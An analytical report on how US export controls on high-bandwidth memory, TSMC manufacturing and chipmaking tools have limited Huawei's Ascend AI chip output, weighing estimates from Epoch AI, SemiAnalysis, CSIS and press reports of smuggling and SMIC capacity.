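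Epoch AI uses those revenues, which both companies publish monthly, to estimate how much HBM was smuggled. It treats any revenue above a baseline as sales of smuggled HBM, divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and assigns 80 percent of the memory to Huawei. For 2026, this gives Huawei enough memory for 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each. At a packaging yield of 80 percent, those chips imply about 12 million gigabytes of smuggled memory and $180 million of excess revenue. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates enough smuggled memory for about 150,000 910Cs, which implies roughly $450 million of excess revenue.

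The result depends heavily on the assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. At $30, the same revenue would represent half as much memory. Chinese buyers on the grey market typically pay several times the price elsewhere, according to Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), so $15 may well be too low. The baseline is also uncertain. Epoch AI describes both companies as Samsung distributors. A distributor's revenue rises with memory prices even if it ships no more memory, and prices rose steeply in late 2025 and 2026.

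But two companies' accounts cannot show smuggling by anyone else. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reports that some Chinese firms were still obtaining foreign HBM3 in June 2026. One route is through foreign offices or partner companies in third countries. In another, packaging firms or middlemen ship partly assembled modules that do not count as finished AI chips, and the buyers remove the HBM and use it in Chinese processors. Epoch AI calls its estimate "highly speculative" and treats it as a scenario.

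### A world with enough HBM

Patel and colleagues compared Huawei's expected output with what it could make if memory did not limit production. They published the comparison in September 2025, so both figures for 2026 were forecasts.

| Year | Expected Ascend output | Output with enough HBM | Loss | Loss as share of output with enough HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 805,000 | 1,175,000 | 370,000 | 31% |
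| 2026 | About 300,000 | Over 5 million | Over 4.7 million | About 94% |

In the column for output with enough HBM, every logic die is assumed to get the memory it needs, so the supply of dies sets the limit. By 2026 most of those dies would have to come from SMIC, because Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of TSMC-made dies to run out by about the middle of the year. In their baseline, SMIC devotes at most 20,000 wafers a month to Ascend chips, a third of its advanced capacity. They describe their yield assumptions as conservative.

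The lower forecast for 2026 assumes that Huawei gets no more foreign HBM and that CXMT makes about 2 million stacks. Patel and colleagues say that is enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, but 2 million stacks would supply only 250,000, even with no packaging losses.

Making five million 910Cs would take 10 million good dies, or 12.5 million if one package in five fails. At about 80 dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers a month would provide 19.2 million dies a year, and 65 percent of them would have to work, which is the highest of the three reported yields Grunewald used in his model. At a yield of 40 percent, SMIC would need to use about 33,000 wafers a month for Ascends, more than half of its advanced capacity. SMIC could do this, but it and Huawei would have to give up other products. Grunewald's median supply of dies would be enough for 3.3 million chips, assuming a lower packaging yield of 70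 percent.

The forecast of 300,000 chips now looks much too low. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, because the company still had foreign HBM at the start of the year, continued to obtain some through smuggling, and designed a chip that does not need HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading language models. Even if Huawei could have made 5 million chips without the limits, Epoch AI's forecast reduces the estimated loss from 4.7 million chips to about 3.5 million.

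The estimate for 2025 has a different problem. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei entered 2026 with enough foreign memory for 430,000 more 910Cs, which is more than the 370,000 chips that Patel and colleagues count as lost in 2025. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei already had the memory to make those chips, and either something else held up production or Huawei was saving memory for later. The ban may still have been the cause, since Huawei would have good reason to ration its stock if it expected no more deliveries, but the chips would then be delayed rather than lost.

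China's requests in trade talks suggest that memory was the tightest limit. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese negotiators asked the United States in 2025 to relax its HBM controls, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography tools. This fits the production estimates, though governments have many reasons for what they request in negotiations.

### Where the memory in 2026's chips comes from

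The table breaks down Epoch AI's 2026 forecast by source of memory. The figures in the two right-hand columns come from applying each chip's specifications to the unit estimates.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e by arithmetic | H100e by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 | 360,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled | 430,000 | 340,000 | 410,000 |
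| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 | 290,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 | About 1.15 million |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign HBM, 16 percent contain Chinese-made HBM, and the remaining half use a substitute. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile of foreign HBM in 2026. From 2027, the company would have to replace those 430,000 910Cs with chips that use domestic or smuggled memory, or do without them.

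Huawei cannot use leftover 910C memory to make more 950DTs. Most of the stockpile is HBM2E in 16-gigabyte stacks, which are too small and too slow for the newer chip.

These estimates vary in reliability. The 750,000 figure for the 950PR comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. The number of 910Cs is calculated from the stockpile, plus the memory for 150,000 chips that Huawei would have saved if smuggled HBM covered part of its 2025 production.

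The 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM look the most doubtful. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that, as of 25 November 2026, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume and Huawei was shipping HBM without naming the source. Reuters adds that Huawei has not said where or how the memory for its 950 series is made. CXMT could be making a custom product for Huawei, or more of the memory could be foreign than Epoch AI assumes. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's total falls to 1.26 million chips and about 760,000 H100e.

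### What the slower memory costs

Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HiBL 1.0 and describes it as a form of HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory common in phones and laptops. A purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the compute dies to be HBM. At the start of 2026, CXMT was already producing LPDDR in large quantities but had very little HBM.

The 950PR has the same 128 gigabytes of memory as a 910C but half the bandwidth. The lower bandwidth matters most when a language model is generating text, which it does one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights and the stored record of the conversation so far.

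Suppose a chip has to read 50 gigabytes for each token. At 1.6 terabytes per second, a 950PR needs about 31 milliseconds, so it can generate at most 32 tokens a second for one user. A 950DT reads the same data in 12.5 milliseconds and could generate up to 80. Slower memory reduces output much less when the chip is processing a user's prompt, because it processes many tokens each time it reads the weights.

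If Huawei could have fitted all 750,000 950PR chips with the 950DT's memory, the total memory bandwidth of its 2026 chips would be almost 50 percent higher, but the usual H100e figure would not change.

But Huawei might have made some 950PRs even without a ban. Nvidia can buy HBM, and it also sells a chip without it, the RTX Pro 6000, which has similar arithmetic speed to the 950PR and the same memory bandwidth. Epoch AI thinks American AI companies may also use that chip to process prompts. Using a cheaper chip for that stage can make sense when HBM is available but expensive. However, Huawei's published plans through 2029 do not include another Ascend with such slow memory, which suggests that the company used slow memory in the 950PR mainly because it was short of HBM.

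### How quickly China can make its own

China's memory industry has plenty of wafers, but it uses few of them for HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate the following capacity for CXMT.

| End of year | All CXMT wafer starts per month | Wafer starts for HBM | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

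Part of the reason is that HBM is hard to make. Its dies are larger than ordinary memory dies and have to perform better, and stacking can crack or warp them. For an eight-layer stack of HBM3, the generation after HBM2E, Wang and colleagues assume that 35 percent of CXMT's memory dies work and that 70 percent of those survive stacking and packaging, for a total yield of about 25 percent. Foreign limits on chipmaking tools add to the difficulty.

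CXMT also has a commercial reason to hold back on HBM. A wafer of ordinary memory yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and in 2026 ordinary memory has a higher margin per bit. The company's operating margin reached about 70 percent in the first quarter, almost entirely from ordinary memory. Its listing prospectus does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese government to push CXMT towards HBM anyway, and their forecast accounts for some of that pressure.

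Wang and colleagues think Chinese chip designers would still choose foreign HBM if they could get it. Without the ban, CXMT would have had fewer customers for its HBM and even less reason to give up profitable wafers to make it. Some of the 240,000 950DTs with domestic HBM probably exist because of the ban, so adding all of them to the chips Huawei could have made with foreign memory would probably overstate the loss.

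Epoch AI uses these wafer forecasts to estimate Huawei's output from domestic HBM alone. It assumes Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65 percent in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba and others buy more. It also assumes XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. On these assumptions, Huawei's output grows from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to just under 1 million in 2028. Measured by memory bandwidth, it grows from about 300,000 to 2.8 million.

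Epoch AI tests an optimistic scenario in which Chinese companies start 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30 percent of them for HBM. That would be 18 times their HBM capacity at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 million to 18 million H100e a year, many times its current output. But some analysts expect only 1.4 million memory wafers a month by then. The calculation also assumes that the Ascend 980, for which Huawei has published no specifications, will have 384 gigabytes of HBM and eight times the 950's speed on 4-bit numbers.

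### CXMT's progress in 2026

CXMT has already missed some of its targets. In October 2025, DIGITIMES reported that CXMT had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei and planned large-scale production in 2026. Some reports at the time said its yield was only slightly below Samsung's. The project then slipped to the second half of 2026, according to Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. By June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT might skip HBM3 and go straight to HBM3E, the generation used in Nvidia's H200 and B200.

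CXMT's first HBM3E appeared in August. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making it in small quantities. Yim wrote in a Reuters summary of that report on 31 August that CXMT planned to expand production in 2027. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, were testing the memory and hoped to use it in products as early as 2027.

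Two months later, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) added details from two unnamed people. CXMT had sent samples to several chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. About 20 to 30 percent of its HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. In testing, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E, and it will probably cost more than foreign equivalents.

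CXMT's yields of 20 to 30 percent are close to the 25 percent that Wang and colleagues assumed for HBM3, which is easier to make, so CXMT may be doing slightly better than they expected. But at those yields, it needs to produce 2 to 3.5 times as much as SK Hynix to get the same number of good parts. Timing matters more for 2026 because, with Epoch AI's five-month lag, wafers that CXMT starts in November or December will not add to Huawei's output until 2027.

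This evidence also helps narrow the range of estimates for domestic supply. AI Frontiers expected Chinese companies to make about 7 million stacks in 2026, enough for 600,000 chips of the 910C's design, and Grunewald's median was the same. Those forecasts are hard to reconcile with a company only preparing for limited production in late October. Patel and colleagues' forecast of 2 million looks more likely, though even that may be too high.

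Huawei and CXMT will both present memory research at a major chip conference in February 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research*. The presentations are a sign of technical progress but little guide to how many high-bandwidth memory stacks the companies can make.

### What the price rises show

Chinese AI chips became much more expensive in 2026. Reuters reported in September that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier. The 910C had risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. Cambricon had raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent, though the company said it had not announced any price increase (观察者网, *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*). Two smaller companies, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, had made similar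 increases. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as its chip supply tightened.

The 950PR has the same compute die as the 950DT. It sold for a little over 80,000 yuan in September, so the version with HBM cost about three times as much. The difference of roughly 170,000 yuan ($25,000) is a rough indication of how scarce fast memory had become, although some of it could reflect other parts of the card or demand for the newer chip.

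Epoch AI had assumed that a 950DT would cost about $20,000, which would give it as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At $37,000, it offers about half as much.

But the 950PR's price rose by about 30 percent during the year even though the chip probably contains no HBM, so an HBM shortage alone does not easily explain the increase. Ordinary memory had also become more expensive, and demand for AI computing in China was growing quickly. The price rises are good evidence that memory was scarce, but weaker evidence that the American ban was the only reason.

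### Would China have obtained the memory anyway?

Memory was scarce everywhere in 2026. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had all sold their entire production capacity for the year, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the American think tank IFP. Micron could meet only 50 to 66 percent of its customers' demand. Samsung was adding nearly 50 percent to its HBM capacity, but mainly for HBM4, a newer generation than Huawei's current chips use. Micron's chief executive expected the shortage to continue beyond 2027, according to 观察者网. On this view, Chinese companies would have had to wait behind many other buyers, and lifting the ban might have brought them little extra HBM.

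The objection is weaker for 2025. Samsung had few Western buyers for its HBM at the end of 2024, and it sold 7 million stacks to China in one month. It could probably have kept selling some of its output to Chinese customers in 2025.

Without the ban, Chinese companies might still have been able to buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) even in 2026. They already pay several times the normal price on the grey market, so they could have outbid some other customers. They could also have signed supply contracts years in advance, as Nvidia and others do. However, each stack they bought would probably have left one fewer for other customers. IFP estimates that making 100,000 Nvidia H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, because the two chips use the same kind of HBM stack. China's gap with American companies would then narrow both because China had more compute and because American companies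 had less, but the American loss would not change how much compute China has forgone.

Huawei's 240,000 950DTs with domestic HBM hold about 23 million gigabytes. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, so by a rough calculation Nvidia's chips would hold about 1.7 billion gigabytes. Epoch also assumes that Nvidia takes 52 percent of world output, which would make the world total about 3.2 billion gigabytes.

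The first two rows of the table use the supplies of logic dies assumed by Patel and colleagues and by Grunewald. In each, the loss is the difference between the 910Cs in that row and Epoch AI's forecast of 880,000 H100e. The last row assumes that Chinese companies could buy another 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026 and that Huawei would again receive 80 percent of them. The 910Cs in that row are additional to Epoch AI's forecast.

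| Foreign HBM available in 2026 | Ascend 910Cs | Share of world HBM in those chips | Huawei's forgone compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for the 5 million chips of Patel and colleagues | 5 million | 20% | 3.2 million H100e |
| Enough for Grunewald's median supply of dies | 3.3 million | 13% | 1.8 million H100e |
| Another 13 million stacks for China | 1 million extra | 4% | 0.8 million H100e |

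Huawei probably could not have bought a fifth of the world's HBM in a year when Nvidia's suppliers were sold out. A 4 percent share is much more plausible, and would still have nearly doubled Huawei's output. That increase is slightly overestimated, because Huawei's forecast output for 2026 includes chips made with stockpiled and smuggled memory, which it would have had less reason to buy without a ban.

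These figures cover only Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that it makes about 80 percent of China's domestically produced AI compute. If other Chinese chip designers lost the same proportion of their output, China's total loss would be about a quarter larger than Huawei's.

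## How much has the loss of TSMC as a manufacturer cost?

Huawei has not been able to legally order its own chips from TSMC since 2020, but intermediaries later obtained about 2.9 million TSMC-made Ascend dies for it. Those dies could account for almost every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025, so the control reduced China's compute much less in those years than it would have if it had kept the dies from Huawei. No one appears to have published an estimate of how much compute China would have with full access to TSMC. With memory in short supply in 2026, more dies of the same kind would add little compute, but denser dies could add more because each would do more arithmetic with the same memory.

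### What a designer loses without TSMC

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei planned to have TSMC produce a 7-nanometre AI chip in 2020. The Chinese government had just ordered its agencies and many state-owned companies to replace foreign technology within three years. Without TSMC, Huawei could not meet this demand, and Nvidia benefited. CSIS does not estimate how many chip sales Huawei lost.

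SMIC, the only Chinese alternative, did not start making 7-nanometre chips until July 2021. Its yield was also much lower than TSMC's. CSIS's sources put it at about 20 percent for Ascend dies in early 2025, while Nvidia got about 41.5 percent when it moved to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020. Nvidia's die was larger, at about 826 square millimetres, and at the same defect density a die the size of Huawei's would have yielded about 49 percent. At that yield, a TSMC wafer would have given Huawei about 39 good dies, compared with 16 from SMIC.

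Huawei also lost access to TSMC's newer processes, which now fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC's best.

### The Sophgo dies

Sophgo is a little-known Chinese chip designer affiliated with a maker of bitcoin-mining hardware. It ordered a chip from TSMC that closely resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made for Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. A foundry cannot tell from a design who developed it or who will use it. But Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* argues that an order from such a company for a chip with tens of billions of transistors should have raised suspicion.

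The arrangement came to light in October 2024, after TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die. Earlier reports had credited SMIC with making it. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and in November the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI-capable chips at 7 nanometres or below to China, according to *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The United States added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. TSMC also dropped PowerAIR, a Singapore company, that year after an internal investigation.

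Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, put the number at nearly 3 million. Patel and colleagues say Huawei received more than 2.9 million, a stock they call its "die bank". In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire dates the production to 2023 and 2024.

Epoch AI values the wafers at roughly $500 million. This fits the possible $1 billion fine that Reuters reported, since US law allows a penalty of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, though US authorities had taken no public action against TSMC by April 2025. At $500 million for the wafers, each die cost about $170, or about $350 for the two in a 910C. A finished 910C sold for about $13,000 at the start of 2026. Huawei could have paid far more for its dies, so it has a strong incentive to look for other intermediaries.

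### How long the stock lasted

A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so 2.9 million dies are enough for 1.45 million 910Cs before packaging losses. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, which would leave about 1.1 million working chips. At the same survival rate, the officials' lower figure of 2 million dies would give 750,000 working chips.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs. They expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. The table converts these figures into dies.

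| Year | Ascends | Dies in those chips | Dies needed if 25% of packages fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 | 510,000 to 760,000 | 680,000 to 1.0 million |
| 2025 | 805,000 | 1.46 million | 1.9 million |
| Both years | 1.31 million | 2.0 to 2.2 million | 2.6 to 3.0 million |

The lower figures for 2024 assume that every chip was a 910B, and the upper figures assume that barely half were. The table counts the rest of the 2025 chips as 910Bs and applies the 910C's packaging losses to both types. The 910B has a simpler package, so its losses are probably lower and the last column may be somewhat too high.

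On these figures, the TSMC dies could have supplied nearly all of Huawei's production for two years. McGuire thinks SMIC may have made few or none of the dies in the 910B and 910C. McGuire's evidence is that the newer Ascend 950 has less processing power, which would be strange if Huawei could already make the 910C's dies in China.

The teardowns of the 910C are consistent with McGuire's view. TechInsights found TSMC dies in multiple samples, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), though all of the samples may have come from early batches.

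Other estimates imply a larger role for SMIC. If Huawei received only 2 million TSMC dies, SMIC would have had to supply another 600,000 to 1 million. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to last until about mid-2026, which suggests that Huawei was using SMIC dies before then. Epoch AI's forecast of 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026 would take about 1.1 million dies at the same packaging yield. If Huawei had used only TSMC dies before 2026, it would have had at most 300,000 left. So either SMIC has made many 910C dies, or Huawei will fall well short of that forecast.

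### What a fully enforced ban would have cost

The Sophgo dies delayed the effect of the TSMC ban. Judging the ban by Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 therefore underestimates how much output Huawei would have lost if TSMC had made no dies for it after 2020.

The evasion restored no more compute than the stock of dies can provide. Each die provides about 0.4 H100e, half as much as a 910C. At a packaging yield of 75 percent, 2.9 million dies provide about 870,000 H100e, almost as much as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

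The loss from a fully enforced ban would have been smaller if SMIC could have replaced some of those dies. CSIS estimated SMIC's 7-nanometre production at 20,000 wafers a month. At a yield of 20 percent, making 2.9 million good dies would have taken about 180,000 wafers, or nine months of that production, and SMIC also needed some of it for phone processors.

Patel and colleagues write that Ascend production would have been much lower without the TSMC dies. But they also expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. That is more than Huawei needed for all the Ascends they expected it to ship that year. Both claims can be true if SMIC made most of its dies too late in the year to go into chips that shipped in 2025. If McGuire's suspicion is right, a fully enforced ban would have eliminated most Ascend production in both years.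 If SMIC made as many dies as Patel and colleagues expected, the ban would have reduced production mainly in 2024 and early 2025.

Some of the lost output would only have been delayed. For every 910C that Huawei could not build in 2025, it would have kept eight foreign HBM stacks. It could have combined them with SMIC dies in 2026, when memory was scarcer than dies. A fully enforced TSMC ban would therefore have reduced output in 2024 and 2025 but probably increased it in 2026. Chinese AI companies would still have had to wait a year or more for the chips.

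### Other Chinese chips at TSMC

An AI data centre also needs network switches and ordinary server processors. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis believe that Huawei has used shell companies to get TSMC to make the switches that link the Ascends in its CloudMatrix 384 system. They also believe that TSMC has made Huawei's data-centre processor on a 5-nanometre process, which is more advanced than the one it used for the Ascend dies. Neither claim has been independently confirmed.

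If they are right, TSMC has indirectly increased China's capacity to make AI chips, because SMIC can use the wafers for Ascend or Cambricon dies instead. The phone processors that Xiaomi and Oppo have legally ordered from TSMC have the same effect.

By a rough calculation, this could free about 31,000 wafers at SMIC for every 10 million phone processors it no longer had to make. A wafer holds about 460 processors of 137 square millimetres, the size of Huawei's, and about 320 of them would work at a yield of 70 percent. At a yield of 40 percent, the same 31,000 wafers would provide a million Ascend dies, enough for 500,000 910Cs before packaging losses. The benefit depends on Huawei having memory for those chips.

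The foundry due-diligence rule of January 2025 made it harder to order chips from TSMC through another company like Sophgo. US officials were concerned that some designers had misrepresented their chips' performance and intended use to foundries, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025). CSIS expected the rule to make it nearly impossible for Chinese AI companies to have TSMC make chips above the performance limits, but warned that a designer on the approved list might secretly order chips for Huawei.

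Some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November 2026, according to a single unnamed source in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Reuters could not verify how these companies arranged production. The chips may have been legal, because TSMC could still test certain Chinese designs itself to see whether they fell below the limits.

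The rule that took effect that day ended this option for the affected customers. TSMC told staff to halt these customers' orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US licence. The customers can generally still use 28- and 40-nanometre processes, but only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC now checks parent companies, major shareholders and shipping routes, including for orders placed through overseas subsidiaries.

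In *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, Morales (2026) reports that the new rule also threatens Chinese chips for phones, televisions and cars. If orders for these chips move to SMIC, they will compete with AI chips for its wafers. But a Chinese phone company that loses access to TSMC could buy processors from MediaTek, a Taiwanese designer on the approved list, instead of ordering its own from SMIC. Because chips take months to make, most of any effect on AI chip output would come in 2027.

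### How much would full access add?

Patel and colleagues estimate how many Ascends Huawei could make with unlimited memory, but there appears to be no equivalent estimate for unlimited access to TSMC. That figure would vary by year. Until December 2024, Chinese companies could buy HBM freely, so Huawei could probably have made more chips if it had had more logic dies. Demand was also strong, with Nvidia reportedly shipping 1 million H20s to China in 2024. But if Huawei's extra chips had replaced Nvidia's, China's total compute would have risen by much less than Huawei's output.

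HBM is scarcer than dies in 2026, so extra dies of the same quality would mainly help Huawei make more 950PRs, and only if it could also buy enough of the slower memory that chip uses.

Better dies would let Huawei get more compute from the same memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 chips provide 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's chips with Chinese-made HBM, and it expects that advantage to reach 9 times by 2028. The table shows how much compute Huawei could produce with the same Chinese HBM if it matched Nvidia's compute per gigabyte.

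| Year | Huawei's forecast output from Chinese HBM | Output at Nvidia's compute per gigabyte | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 120,000 H100e | 320,000 H100e | 200,000 H100e |
| 2028 | Just under 1 million H100e | About 9 million H100e | About 8 million H100e |

These gains are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Nvidia's advantage comes partly from its designs and from how much memory it puts in each chip, and access to TSMC would not give Huawei either. Twice the transistor density would roughly double the compute from the same area of silicon, all else being equal, for a gain of about 120,000 H100e in 2026 and 1 million in 2028. Huawei could gain more compute by using more silicon per gigabyte of memory. Epoch AI notes that this could make SMIC's wafer output the bottleneck, which access to TSMC would ease.

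Better logic dies would add almost no memory bandwidth in 2026. Huawei's chips already provide slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's, and any increase would have to come mainly from the memory. Access to TSMC would therefore help much more with training than with generating text.

Even without the ban, Huawei might not have been able to buy as many advanced dies from TSMC as it wanted, because it would have had to compete with other customers for capacity. CSIS notes that shortages of TSMC capacity have held back Nvidia's sales.

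## How much have the limits on chipmaking tools cost?

Without TSMC, Huawei depends on SMIC, whose output depends on the machines it can buy. Limits on chipmaking tools reduce the number of good logic dies SMIC can make, the compute in each die, and CXMT's ability to make HBM. No published estimate covers the total loss. The effect on compute per die is the clearest, since SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors in the same area as TSMC's. The effect on volume is harder to measure, partly because Chinese companies have bought so many DUV machines.

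### Printing without EUV

EUV machines print with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, use 193-nanometre light and sharpen the image with a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer, but they still cannot print the finest layers of a 7-nanometre chip in one exposure. SMIC therefore repeats the dozen or so most critical of the chip's more than 80 lithography steps two, three or four times, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

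The report estimates that Chinese factories need 1.5 to 2 times as much machine time per wafer as TSMC does with EUV, so the same number of machines can process only half to two-thirds as many wafers. It also estimates that SMIC's costs at 5 nanometres are 40 to 50 percent higher than TSMC's, and that SMIC's yields are as low as 20 percent.

Every extra exposure lowers yield because it has to line up with the earlier ones and can create new defects. AI chips lose the most yield because their dies are so large. Epoch AI's example of a phone processor with a 70 percent yield implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. The table shows how much yield each kind of die would gain if SMIC halved that defect rate.

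| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield at 0.0026 defects per mm² | Yield with half as many defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone processor | 137 | 70% | 84% |
| Ascend 950 die | 400 | 35% | 59% |
| Ascend 910C die | 665 | 18% | 42% |
| Die near the maximum size | 800 | 12% | 35% |

Halving the defects gives SMIC a fifth more phone processors but 2.4 times as many 910C dies. So a tool control that makes a process slightly dirtier or less precise can greatly reduce AI chip production while barely affecting phone chip production.

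TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) similarly concluded that N+3, SMIC's newest process in mass production, is good enough for phones but not viable for data-centre AI chips, because yields on such large dies would be too low. The finding followed a teardown of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes on N+3. Epoch AI, however, reports that Huawei uses N+3 for the Ascend 950. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if Huawei shrank the 950's dies to make N+3 usable.

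### How many wafers can SMIC process?

Later reports give reason to doubt that Patel and colleagues' figures for SMIC's advanced capacity are as conservative as they say.

In February 2026, Nikkei's sources said China was making fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at the 7-nanometre level and possibly 5, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). The bank UBS estimated 30,000 to 50,000 a month for 2025, but Shilov, writing for Tom's Hardware, understands this to include processes as old as 22 and 28 nanometres. If so, the output of SMIC's 7-nanometre lines would be considerably lower.

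| Estimate | What it counts | 2025 or early 2026 (wafers a month) | Later (wafers a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | 45,000 | 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei, via TrendForce | China's output at about 7 nm and possibly 5 nm | Under 20,000 | Target of 100,000 in one to two years |
| UBS, via Shilov | China's capacity at 22/28 nm and below | 30,000 to 50,000 | Target of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027 |

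The estimates may differ partly because some measure a factory's output and others its installed capacity, which can be much higher. But 45,000 wafers at 7 nanometres is hard to reconcile with a UBS range whose maximum is 50,000 for a much broader group of processes.

The disagreement over SMIC's capacity matters little for Huawei's actual output in 2026. Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million Ascends requires about 1.1 million good dies of the 910C's size and 2.7 million of the 950's, if a fifth of packages fail. If 40 percent of the larger dies work and the smaller ones have the same defect density, SMIC would need about 66,000 wafers for the year, or 5,500 a month. If only 20 percent of the larger dies worked, it would still need fewer than 10,000 a month, which is within even the lowest estimate of its capacity.

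The estimate of China's advanced chipmaking capacity matters much more for working out what Huawei could have made with unlimited memory. The estimate that Huawei could have made 5 million Ascends without the HBM limits assumes up to 20,000 wafers a month for those chips alone. If China's entire advanced output is below 20,000 wafers a month and phones need part of it, a shortage of logic dies would have kept Huawei well below 5 million.

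Smaller designers may already be short of wafers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate problem for China's AI chip companies than their design skills. TrendForce has also warned that this limited capacity could hold back Cambricon. Huawei is SMIC's most important advanced customer, so it can have more dies than it has memory for, while its rivals wait for both dies and memory.

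### The machines China already has

A shortage of lithography machines probably does not explain SMIC's low capacity. ASML shipped 129 of its best immersion machines worldwide in 2024. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese companies bought close to 90 of them, based on China's 70 percent share of ASML's immersion sales that year. Each machine could make up to 2.4 million exposures a year if it never stopped.

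A wafer that needs 80 lithography steps, with a dozen of them repeated one to three times, takes 92 to 116 exposures. At 60,000 wafers a month, SMIC would make 66 million to 84 million exposures a year, which is the theoretical maximum for 28 to 35 immersion machines. If the machines run at half that rate, SMIC would need 56 to 70, fewer than Chinese companies bought in 2024. China has several hundred.

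Many of those machines make older kinds of chip, and SMIC does not own all of them. Still, the calculation suggests that other things limit SMIC's 7-nanometre lines at least as much. A factory also needs machines for etching, deposition and inspection, and engineers who can make a difficult process work reliably.

Chinese companies could buy so much because the Netherlands did not complete its controls on advanced immersion machines and measurement tools until September 2024, almost two years after the American rules. The American Enterprise Institute calls this a two-year window for stockpiling. ASML's sales to China reached nearly $12 billion in 2024, more than a third of its revenue.

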